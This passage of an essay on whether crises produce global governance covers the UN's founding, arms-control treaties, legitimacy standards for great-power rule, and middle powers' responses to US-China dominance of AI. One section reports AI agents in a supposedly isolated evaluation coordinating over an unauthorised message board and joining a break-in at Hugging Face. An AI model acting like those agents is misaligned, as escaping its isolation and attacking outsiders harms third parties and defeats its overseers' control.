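A shock can change what a government believes about a danger. Suppose a government sees a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would do it 100 units of harm (the figures are invented). A treaty would remove the danger, but the lost freedom of action would do the government 2 units of harm a year. The treaty would prevent only half a unit of harm a year on average, so the government refuses it. If a near miss raises the estimate to 4 per cent, the treaty would prevent an average of 4 units a year and is worth signing.

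But fear fades after a crisis. If the estimate halves every two years, the treaty only just breaks even after two years, and after five the estimate is about 0.7 per cent, so negotiators would have to finish within the first two years.

A shock can also weaken the people who defend the old order. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Soviet officials found it much harder to justify keeping nuclear accidents secret. A shock can set a deadline too, as it did in the autumn of 2008, when governments worked through weekends to announce bank rescues before markets opened on Monday.

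### What winners do after a war

States have mostly rebuilt international order after major wars, as the American political scientist Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2000). His turning points are 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that wins such a war gains a "windfall" of power. It can then dominate the others, withdraw, or try to build a lasting order that the others accept. To build one, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Since 1815, leading states have increasingly done this by joining institutions that limit their own power too.

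Suppose that a winner and a weaker state have 100 units to divide in each of three decades. If the winner dominates, quarrelling wastes 20 units each decade. The winner takes 60 of the remaining 80 in the first decade, 40 in the second and 20 in the third, as its lead shrinks. The weaker state gets the rest, so each ends up with 120. If an institution split everything equally without a quarrel, each would get 150. The winner would give up 10 units in the first decade and gain 40 over the next two.

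The winner has a reason to share only because it expects to decline. If it expected to take 60 units every decade, domination would bring it 180. A country that believed its lead in AI would last might therefore prefer domination to sharing, although this is an inference from a theory about wars.

Ikenberry expects binding institutions to form most easily when one state is far stronger than the rest and when the members are democracies, whose commitments are more reliable. The United States and China fit neither condition well. A pandemic or an AI accident might also hurt everyone without producing a winner. But a great war may not be necessary. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) counts the end of the Cold War among the great postwar moments, though it happened without a war between the superpowers.

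The winners of the Second World War designed the United Nations before the fighting ended. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted a plan in Washington between August and October 1944. In February 1945 Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed at Yalta on how the veto would work. With few exceptions, they invited to the founding conference only countries that had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March.

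Delegates from 50 countries signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June, seven weeks after Germany surrendered. During the argument over the veto, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft to show the smaller countries that without the veto there would be no Charter. The US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July, nine days before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

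The UN was a response to the war, not to the atomic bomb. The bomb was a second shock, and it produced much less. In January 1946, the General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy, where the American and Soviet plans deadlocked.

### Fear of the danger and fear of the rival

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments so often fail to act on threats to everyone. The obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, which covers the atomic talks of the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. Sears concludes that because no world body can declare an emergency on behalf of humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree to treat a threat as a danger to all humankind. If they don't, each treats it as a matter of national security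 and tries to get ahead of the others.

He thinks three things affect which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which groups in each country have the influence to define the threat, and what leaders believe. Agreement fails when "fear of 'the Other'" is greater than fear of the threat. That fits 1946, when each superpower worried more about the other's bombs than about bombs in general.

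If Sears is right, a shock can push governments either way. A leader who sees an AI system shut down a hospital might decide to limit such systems, or to build better ones than a rival has. Even equally alarmed governments might want different remedies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of how the United States, the European Union and China discuss AI, finds that American policy treats threats as risks to manage through assessment and the market, while the EU sees them as possible violations of rights and China sees them as dangers to social stability and national development.

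Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is more hopeful. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. It may well be, but the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated over atomic energy in 1946 and failed to agree on how to control it.

### Six crises

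The table gives the first important rule or body that followed each crisis.

| Shock | New rule or body, and how long it took | Who wrote it | Whom it bound | Did participation widen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | UN Charter, seven weeks after Germany's surrender | Four great powers, then 50 countries | All members | From 51 members to 193, with the same five vetoes |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, nine months | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | Its members, which could test only underground | To more than 120 countries, but never China or France |
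| India's nuclear test, 1974 | Published limits on nuclear exports, more than three and a half years | Seven supplier countries, later 15 | The suppliers, by voluntary agreement | To 48 countries, but not India |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and giving help, five months | Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Countries that joined | To more than 100 countries |
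| Financial crisis, 2008 | First summit of G20 leaders, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed | 19 countries and the EU | Nobody in law | The African Union joined in 2023 |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, more than five years | Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) | Nobody until enough countries ratify it | The United States left the talks in 2025 |

The number of deaths does not explain how fast governments acted. The missile crisis killed very few people, while the WHO estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) describes how countries hoarded protective equipment, closed borders to little effect and spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* (Kahler, 2026) cites the pandemic treaty as an example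 of how slow a large forum is when it has to reach consensus.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Chernobyl conventions also came from a large organisation. But they required very little of governments, since telling the neighbours about an accident causes only some embarrassment. The Pandemic Agreement raised the harder question of how many vaccines rich countries should share in return for samples of dangerous microbes. Limits on AI or nuclear weapons would require the great powers to give up more than either of these agreements did.

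The fast responses also built on earlier work. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958. After Three Mile Island, the International Atomic Energy Agency had drawn up guidelines on reporting accidents, and its members turned them into a treaty after Chernobyl. Finance ministers had been meeting as the G20 since 1999. The nearest equivalents for the arrangements compared here are private drafts, such as the Second UN Charter and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty on AI. No government has negotiated over either.

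In every row, governments wrote the rules. Wider participation meant more governments, and citizens never got a vote. This record suggests that a crisis is more likely to produce some form of great-power cooperation than global democracy, because leaders in a hurry turn to whoever can already act.

In April 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, five Latin American presidents proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of the region. The resulting treaty opened for signature in 1967, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. By 1979 the five recognised nuclear powers had all promised not to use nuclear weapons against its members. Third states had written a rule that the great powers accepted, but those powers gave up little, since none of them had plans that depended on using nuclear weapons there.

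The 2008 crisis is another reason for some optimism about participation. The seven rich democracies that had long coordinated economic policy needed help from countries such as China, so they worked through a larger group. But members of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in crisis, agreed only in 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, and the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, long after the emergency had ended.

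### Shocks that changed little

A list of famous crises leaves out shocks that people have forgotten because they led to no reform. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Jebari and Adler cite it as evidence that rivalry makes states careless. The leak was also a strong argument for adding inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the members never added them.

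In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning system by mistake, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers found the error within minutes, and no new treaty followed.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that all attempts to get nuclear weapons or climate change treated as an emergency for all humanity have so far failed. They also complain that scholars neglect unsuccessful cases. To find out whether shocks help, researchers would have to count the cases in all four boxes below.

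| | New rule or body | Little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **After a shock** | Partial Test Ban Treaty, Chernobyl conventions | Sverdlovsk leak, false alarm of 1979 |
| **Without a sudden shock** | Biological Weapons Convention, direct elections to the European Parliament | Most years, for most dangers |

The lower left box shows that governments sometimes act without a disaster. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought they had little military use, and most countries accepted a ban within a few years. Nobody has counted enough cases to compare the rows properly. The evidence supports the modest claim that a shock can speed up an agreement the great powers already find acceptable.

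Confident predictions about the outcome of a shock have a poor record. Jebari and Adler recount that in 1947 the American writer James Burnham expected the atomic bomb to lead to either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with sole control of nuclear weapons. Almost 80 years later, neither has happened.

### What kind of catastrophe would serve

If Craig is right that a nuclear war would come too late to create a world state, a useful shock has to be big enough to make governments act but small enough to leave them able to. Covid-19 killed about 0.2 per cent of the world's people in two years, compared with about 3 per cent in the Second World War, and was apparently too small a shock, or the wrong kind.

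Whether a crisis produces new institutions probably depends more on where the damage falls than on the total. The Second World War left the American mainland almost untouched and the United States with by far the largest economy, so it could pay for new institutions and host the conferences that designed them. An engineered pandemic that struck every capital at once might kill fewer people but leave no government able to lead.

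A disaster that governments do not survive might also come before any useful warning. Suppose a technology has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that governments survive and a 1 per cent chance of causing one that they do not. If only one in three of the survivable disasters frightens the great powers into acting, the chance of a useful warning is also 1 per cent a year, and the fatal disaster is as likely as not to come first.

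The cause of a crisis matters too. No great power supported the terrorists who attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, the Security Council unanimously ordered every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime. In April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing on nuclear technology, the Council ordered all countries to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. In both cases, the Council's 15 member governments made law for the rest of the world, which is about as close as the UN has come to joint rule by the great powers.

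Neither order limited the permanent members' own weapons, and by March 2003 they were bitterly divided over Iraq. A terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen might therefore lead to strict rules for the world's laboratories but leave the great powers' own programmes alone.

A disaster that one great power blames on another could make either arrangement less likely. American and Chinese officials blamed each other's countries for Covid-19. The UN secretary-general called for a worldwide ceasefire on 23 March 2020, but the Security Council did not back him until 1 July, largely because the two countries disagreed about whether the resolution should mention the WHO. An AI system that attacked power grids could be even more divisive, because it might be unclear whether its owner had ordered the attack or lost control of the system.

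Much would also depend on who was in office. Kahler argues that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia increasingly rely on small circles of loyalists, who have strong incentives to tell them what they want to hear. Such leaders also push aside the officials whose foreign contacts keep cooperation going. One such set of contacts, the network of central banks, was one of the things that worked in the 2008 financial crisis. A strong leader could strike a deal more quickly than a cautious bureaucracy, but other governments would have less reason to believe it would last.

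### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a small test of these ideas. The agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as Muncaster reported in *OpenAI* (2026).

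The incident was well suited to producing agreement in one respect, because OpenAI admitted responsibility and nobody could blame a rival country. But it was small. Nobody died, and the damage fell mainly on one company.

American policy had already begun to change. Kahn and Forlini date the shift to April, when security officials became alarmed at how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses in software. In June President Trump invited AI companies to let the government test models before release, and his administration briefly used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. In late June Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). All of this happened before anyone outside the companies knew about the break-in.

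Some later steps were plainly responses to the break-in. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, the German broadcaster DW reported. The bill would let federal authorities halt AI models. On 31 July, campaign groups called the break-in a "historic inflection point" in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley planned an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). In November, California sued the company, the Los Angeles Times reported.

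The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. Six House members introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, and it would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, pointed to the break-in, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* traces the bill to a discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. As with the Chernobyl conventions, the shock seems to have sped up work already under way.

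In September three senators, including the Republican majority leader, tried to agree on a safety bill. People familiar with the talks told reporters that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction, as LaCasse recounts. Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

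In *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious proposals in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. A White House group had also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The break-in may have contributed to both, but so may Mythos, Coxon's resignation and the November elections. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Kahn and Forlini that he doubted the break-in would lead to regulation by itself, but thought a series of alarms might.

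The break-in's international effect is even less clear. Two months before it, the United States and China had already agreed to hold talks on AI, and the two announcements of their incident channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, do not mention Hugging Face. Bessent had discussed the break-in publicly, so it may have influenced the American side. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, but nearly five months after the break-in, there is no comparable treaty on AI.

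The break-in also gave Americans a new reason to compete with China. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack because the leading American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that US policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones.

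## Which arrangement would have the right to rule

If a crisis put a few great powers in charge, other countries would still have to decide whether they ought to obey. An institution has the right to rule, in the normative sense, when it is justified in making and enforcing rules and those under the rules have a moral reason to obey or at least not to obstruct them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, add that this reason must hold whatever people think of a particular rule. For example, a laboratory director who thinks a legitimate body's list of banned DNA sequences is too long should still follow it while arguing for a shorter one.

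Sociological legitimacy, the belief that an institution has the right to rule, affects whether its rules work. Interests can change and threats can stop working, so Buchanan and Keohane expect support to last longer when it also rests on moral reasons.

### Fair procedure and good results

People may accept an institution because it decides fairly or because it protects them. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy. Supporters of global democracy rely mainly on fair procedure, since they think everyone affected should have a say. The case for joint rule by the great powers depends almost entirely on whether it would protect people.

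A fairer procedure can also improve results by winning more cooperation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a great-power council's rules would stop 90 per cent of attempts to make a dangerous pathogen in laboratories that cooperate, while an elected parliament's looser rules would stop 80 per cent. If 70 per cent of laboratories cooperate with the council and 95 per cent with the parliament, the council stops about 63 per cent of all attempts and the parliament 76 per cent. Willing cooperation probably matters less for AI training, where inspectors would deal with a few large companies.

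Eva Erman, who spoke at the London conference on world government, and the political theorist Markus Furendal apply the contrast to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They object that writers on AI governance mostly ask which arrangements would lead to good outcomes, and neglect who is entitled to decide. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. They argue that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important features it would need to be legitimate, and that handing more decisions to AI systems would make this worse.

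In their view, a treaty between the United States and China could prevent a disaster and still lack the right to rule. They distinguish between kinds of decision, which suggests that the democratic minimum does not require a world vote on every technical limit.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane require less democracy than Erman and Furendal do, but they do not think good results alone give an institution the right to rule. They reject the consent of all states as a test, because a tyranny has no legitimate authority to pass on. They do not think the consent of democracies is enough either, since democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. They deny that a global institution has to be democratic in the way a state does. They too doubt that the world has a demos, and they add that a federation built from existing states would include many illegitimate ones.

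Their own standard combines several requirements:

- Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. They call this minimal moral acceptability.
- It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get.
- It must have integrity, so that its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.
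- It must be accountable. Outsiders need enough information to judge it, and they must be able to challenge who gets to hold it to account.

An institution has a stronger claim to rule the more of these requirements it meets and the more fully it meets them. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which have no armies. Extending their standard to a condominium or a world state is an inference, and an institution that can use force should probably meet it more fully.

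| Requirement | Joint rule by the United States and China | An elected world parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democracies | Weak: one ruler is a democracy, and others might sign under pressure | Strong among countries that join freely |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Depends on how the rulers treat people in third states | Depends on courts that can stop a majority from abusing a minority |
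| Comparative benefit | Strong for AI training, weak for pathogens | Weak until large countries join and it can enforce its rules |
| Integrity | Doubtful if the rulers exempt themselves or their friends | Doubtful if members ignore its laws without penalty |
| Accountability | Each ruler can check the other, but outsiders can punish neither | Voters can remove members, at least where elections are free |

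A treaty between the two powers would start with the consent of only one democracy. More democracies would probably sign, but under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, a country that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips. Buchanan and Keohane call a weak democracy's membership of the World Trade Organization "hardly voluntary" for a similar reason. A world parliament would have the same problem if countries had to join to get vaccines.

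The great powers' past conduct raises doubts about the integrity of their joint rule. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. The United States likewise became more lenient about Pakistan's nuclear programme once it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A world parliament that seated every government's delegates would risk losing credibility because of its members. This happened to the UN's Commission on Human Rights, where governments notorious for abuses held seats and Libya held the chair in 2003.

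Accountability to the wrong people does not help establish a right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been closely accountable to its biggest donors, but that this does little for the people its projects affect. The United States and China could likewise inspect each other thoroughly and tell the other 191 UN members nothing. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since inspection reports could expose military sites or company secrets. But the rulers could still publish how many sites they inspected, how many violations they found and what they did about them. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

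Joint rule does best on comparative benefit, but that advantage may not last. Under the standard, an institution's right to rule comes into question once an acceptable alternative would bring much greater benefits and changing to it would not be too burdensome. Even if joint rule deserved obedience at first, it could lose that right when a broader arrangement became workable.

### The complaint about inequality

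The international lawyer Gerry Simpson, in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), describes a long history of "legalised hegemony", in which the law gives the strongest states privileges that weaker states recognise. The Security Council is the clearest modern case. A small country can still be equal before a court under such a system, but it has less say over the law the court applies. Under a condominium, Fiji might be able to complain that an inspector had broken the rules, but would have had no part in writing them.

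Bull defended privileges of this kind because great powers had duties as well as rights. But by 1980, in *The Great Irresponsibles?*, he judged that the two most important powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, were failing in those duties. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan a few months before, and arms control between the superpowers had stalled. The charge is damaging because Bull himself had given the best-known defence of joint management by the great powers. If their privileges are justified by the duties they perform, they lose that justification when they stop performing them.

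The Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn the same complaint for decades. After India's nuclear tests of 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Because of the 1967 cut-off, a country's conduct since then cannot change its status. A member without the bomb can face sanctions for building one, while a recognised nuclear power keeps its status even if it does nothing about disarmament. Each of the five recognised powers can also veto any sanctions in the Security Council.

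Many countries without nuclear weapons eventually lost patience, and on 7 July 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined. The treaty took effect in 2021 and now has more than 70 members, but it has not eliminated any warheads.

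The nuclear powers can make two true points in their defence, but neither explains why the five should keep their privileges permanently. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, and a small country is safer if its neighbours do not have the bomb, even when France does.

A treaty on AI could freeze inequality in a similar way. Under the institute's draft, American and Chinese companies would keep the strongest models, and a country that had not yet built one could not catch up while the ban on training lasted. The effect would be milder than with nuclear weapons, because people in other countries can already download models that are only months behind.

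### Unequal rule for a limited time

Defenders of joint rule can reply that equality does little for people killed in a catastrophe. Buchanan and Keohane's standard leaves some room for this reply. An institution that failed one or two of the substantive tests might still be legitimate if no workable alternative existed, having no institution would be "sufficiently grim", and there were reason to think the institution could and would correct its faults.

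A treaty between the United States and China to stop a dangerous AI project might meet the condition about alternatives, since no world parliament is available. It is harder to settle whether the danger is grave enough, and the two governments would be judging an argument for their own power. The Roman Republic partly guarded against this problem by usually separating the people who declared an emergency from the person who gained power from it. A consul named the dictator, normally at the Senate's request, and the dictator was supposed to leave office within six months.

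The promise to correct faults needs the most support, because the powers would be asking others to trust them. They could accept duties that outsiders can check.

| Duty | What the rulers would have to do | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the same limits | Stop their own companies' banned training before punishing anyone else | Inspectors from third states join visits to American and Chinese data centres |
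| Accept an end date | Give up their special powers after, say, five years unless most third states vote to renew them | The treaty states the date and the voting rule |
| Hear complaints | Let an independent reviewer lift sanctions imposed by mistake | The reviewer publishes each decision |
| Share the benefits | Provide vaccines, access to existing AI systems or compensation | Third states compare deliveries with a published schedule |
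| Keep to one subject | Never use the inspectors or sanctions in disputes over trade or territory | The reviewer can rule that a measure goes too far |

The end date would be the hardest to preserve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ran out in 1995, and countries without nuclear weapons agreed to make the treaty permanent, partly in return for a promise to finish a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. Once the treaty was permanent, they could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Negotiators finished the test ban, but it has never taken effect. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

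That threat was never very attractive, because a lapse would have endangered the countries making it. A better design would keep the safety limits in force and end only the rulers' privileges. If third states refused to renew those privileges, the American and Chinese governments would lose their special votes, but their companies would still be barred from training banned models.

The Security Council's treatment of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, shows how outsiders can win a right to complain. In 2001 the Council put Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. He had no fair chance to see or answer the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU measure against him. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list, and in 2012 the Council removed Kadi. The Council depended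 on European governments to freeze the money, so a European court could block enforcement there if the Council's procedure was unfair.

A condominium could have a reasonable claim to temporary obedience if it accepted all five duties. Without any of them, it would be asking other countries to trust its judgment about both the danger and the remedy.

### The case against a world majority

An elected world parliament would also face objections, because people in rich countries could expect to lose many votes. Only about one person in six lives in a high-income country. If a parliament of 1,000 members allotted seats by population, the Netherlands would have two. The other 998 members could order the Dutch company ASML to sell its chip-printing machines cheaply or to stop making them. Losing some votes is part of democracy, but a small group that loses on every important question has less reason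 to accept the system.

A constitution could limit the parliament to a short list of dangers, require compensation for seized property, and require decisions to win a majority of countries as well as of members. The Dutch might still prefer their present independence. But they would be better off with two seats and a court than under joint rule by the United States and China, where they would have no seats and Washington would tell them what had been decided.

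Autocratic governments are a more serious problem, because most of the world's people live under them. If a ruler picks the delegates, Buchanan and Keohane's argument about consent applies, and those delegates' votes add nothing to the parliament's right to rule. A secret ballot in the parliament would make it harder for governments to punish delegates for their votes, but it would also prevent voters in free countries from knowing how their own delegates voted.

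Joint rule would also let unelected rulers speak for their people. China would have about 172 of the 1,000 seats in a parliament apportioned by population, but its government would have half the power in an equal partnership with the United States. Someone who objects to the parliament on these grounds should object more strongly to the partnership.

The last complaint, that voters know very little about DNA synthesis or the training of AI models, also applies to nuclear power stations, which national parliaments regulate with expert advice. Experts might estimate, for example, that a stricter limit would cut the yearly risk of a disaster from 1 per cent to half a per cent and delay some new medicines by two years, but their expertise does not settle whether the lower risk is worth the delay. A president deciding this at a summit has no special knowledge of that either.

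The distance between voters and officials is still a drawback. Buchanan and Keohane warn that a voter's influence fades as decisions pass down a longer line of officials. In a world parliament, the line would run from the voter to a member, a committee, an agency and an inspector in another country. Free newspapers and independent monitoring groups would have to make up for some of the lost influence, but many countries do not allow them.

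### How excluded states have responded

Surveys show wide support for a democratic world government but give little evidence of how people would regard joint rule. Governments' reactions to American and Chinese dominance of AI are better evidence. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition". He called for middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the great powers, to coordinate more closely, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. In April Britain said it would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

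Two months later, American allies found out how little control they had over their access to AI. Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks afterwards, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Mythos and a related model for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

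European complaints grew with each summit between Trump and Xi. According to Decode39's *G2. Europe watches Trump-Xi pragmatism*, officials in Brussels feared in May that the United States and China would begin to manage parts of the international system between themselves. In September the president of the European Commission endorsed slowing AI development, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN for control of the most advanced models. García Herrero (2026) argues in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither the endorsement nor the call affected the leaders' meeting that month. Her "N-2" group is every country except the United States and China.

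When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, European leaders rejected any "Yalta 2.0" deal over Ukraine, according to Euronews' *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi* (2026). At the Yalta conference in 1945, three leaders made decisions about other countries' futures. In *Trump, Xi and Putin leave Europe out in the cold*, Perry (2026) points out that the combined economy of the EU and Britain is larger than that of China and Russia, and blames Europe's exclusion mainly on its own divisions and low defence spending.

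Not all of these complaints are arguments for global democracy. If Europe joined the great powers in ruling, the group would be larger but would still exclude Fiji and Cameroon.

China has offered countries outside the American group a place in its World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. It describes the body as outside the UN system, although China has said it prefers to govern AI through the UN.

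The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founding countries make up 15 per cent of the UN's members. The agreement's stated aims are to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. It may bring members training and technology, but that falls far short of giving Indonesia or Ethiopia a vote on what Chinese companies build.

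The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the summer and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter under which countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the United States would send it. Brookings notes that the draft does not mention China, so its wording could also cover a joint project by middle powers. Kazakhstan had joined both groups.

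For now, the rivalry between the United States and China gives some third states bargaining power. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes "swing countries" that both sides want to win over, and says Kazakhstan has benefited from American and Chinese investment but remains in a precarious position. Joint rule would take much of that power away. If the United States and China agreed on the rules, Kazakhstan could no longer turn to one when it disliked the other's terms.

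### When refusal would matter

A country's refusal to obey would matter most if the rulers needed something only that country could supply. For AI, the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory those chips need. The Dutch government could seriously weaken a ban by letting ASML sell to a country the rulers had cut off. Refusing to sign would barely weaken the ban if the government kept its export controls.

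Winter-Levy and his colleagues think governments should look for such positions in the supply chain, because these positions are useful in almost every future the article considers. But Brookings advises middle powers not to use their suppliers to apply pressure, since the United States could respond by restricting advanced chips or using its security relationships against them. Both can be right, because a country may gain influence from being able to refuse supplies, even if it never does. A cutoff would take effect slowly, though, since data centres that already have their chips could keep running for years.

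Refusal can also weaken inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil has declined to sign it. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Inspectors have less access there than in countries that accepted the agreement, though nobody has shown that Brazil is building a bomb.

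Poorer countries have the most leverage in negotiations over biology. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Researchers needed the samples to track how the virus was changing. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed that companies benefiting from shared flu samples would contribute money and promise some of their vaccines or other products for a pandemic. A country with no important chip suppliers or leading AI companies has nothing comparable to withhold in negotiations over an AI treaty.

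## Tyranny, collapse and the cost of waiting

Third states can bargain with chips or virus samples only while the rulers need those supplies. Critics of world government fear a ruler who no longer needs anything from anyone. Either joint rule or a world parliament could also break apart, perhaps leaving the world in more danger than before.

### A state with no rivals

In *Perpetual Peace*, written in the 1790s, Kant preferred separate states, even with the constant danger of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then decay into anarchy. He hoped instead for peace through a balance among vigorous competitors.

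The economist Bryan Caplan worries about a despotism that might never end. In extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes, which tried to control every part of life, did not last long. Hitler's fell in less than 13 years, and Soviet and Chinese rule became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks free countries helped bring this about by making it hard for these regimes to raise loyal successors. Future leaders who were allowed to learn from abroad might lose faith in the system, but a regime that kept them from doing so fell behind. A totalitarian world state would not face this choice, and there would be no foreign army to defeat it.

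North Korea suggests that free rivals are not always enough to bring down a tyranny. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 beside a neighbour that is now rich and democratic. Caplan observes in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6* that nuclear weapons let the Kims ignore world opinion.

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). In the full chapter, he raises this to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. He admits these are guesses. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5 per cent.

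In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin objects even to a world state that stays democratic, because nobody could leave it. One vote almost never changes an election, but a person who emigrates does choose a government and has good reason to study the choice. Somin accepts that a world state might open its internal borders, which would help people escape a bad local government but not the central one.

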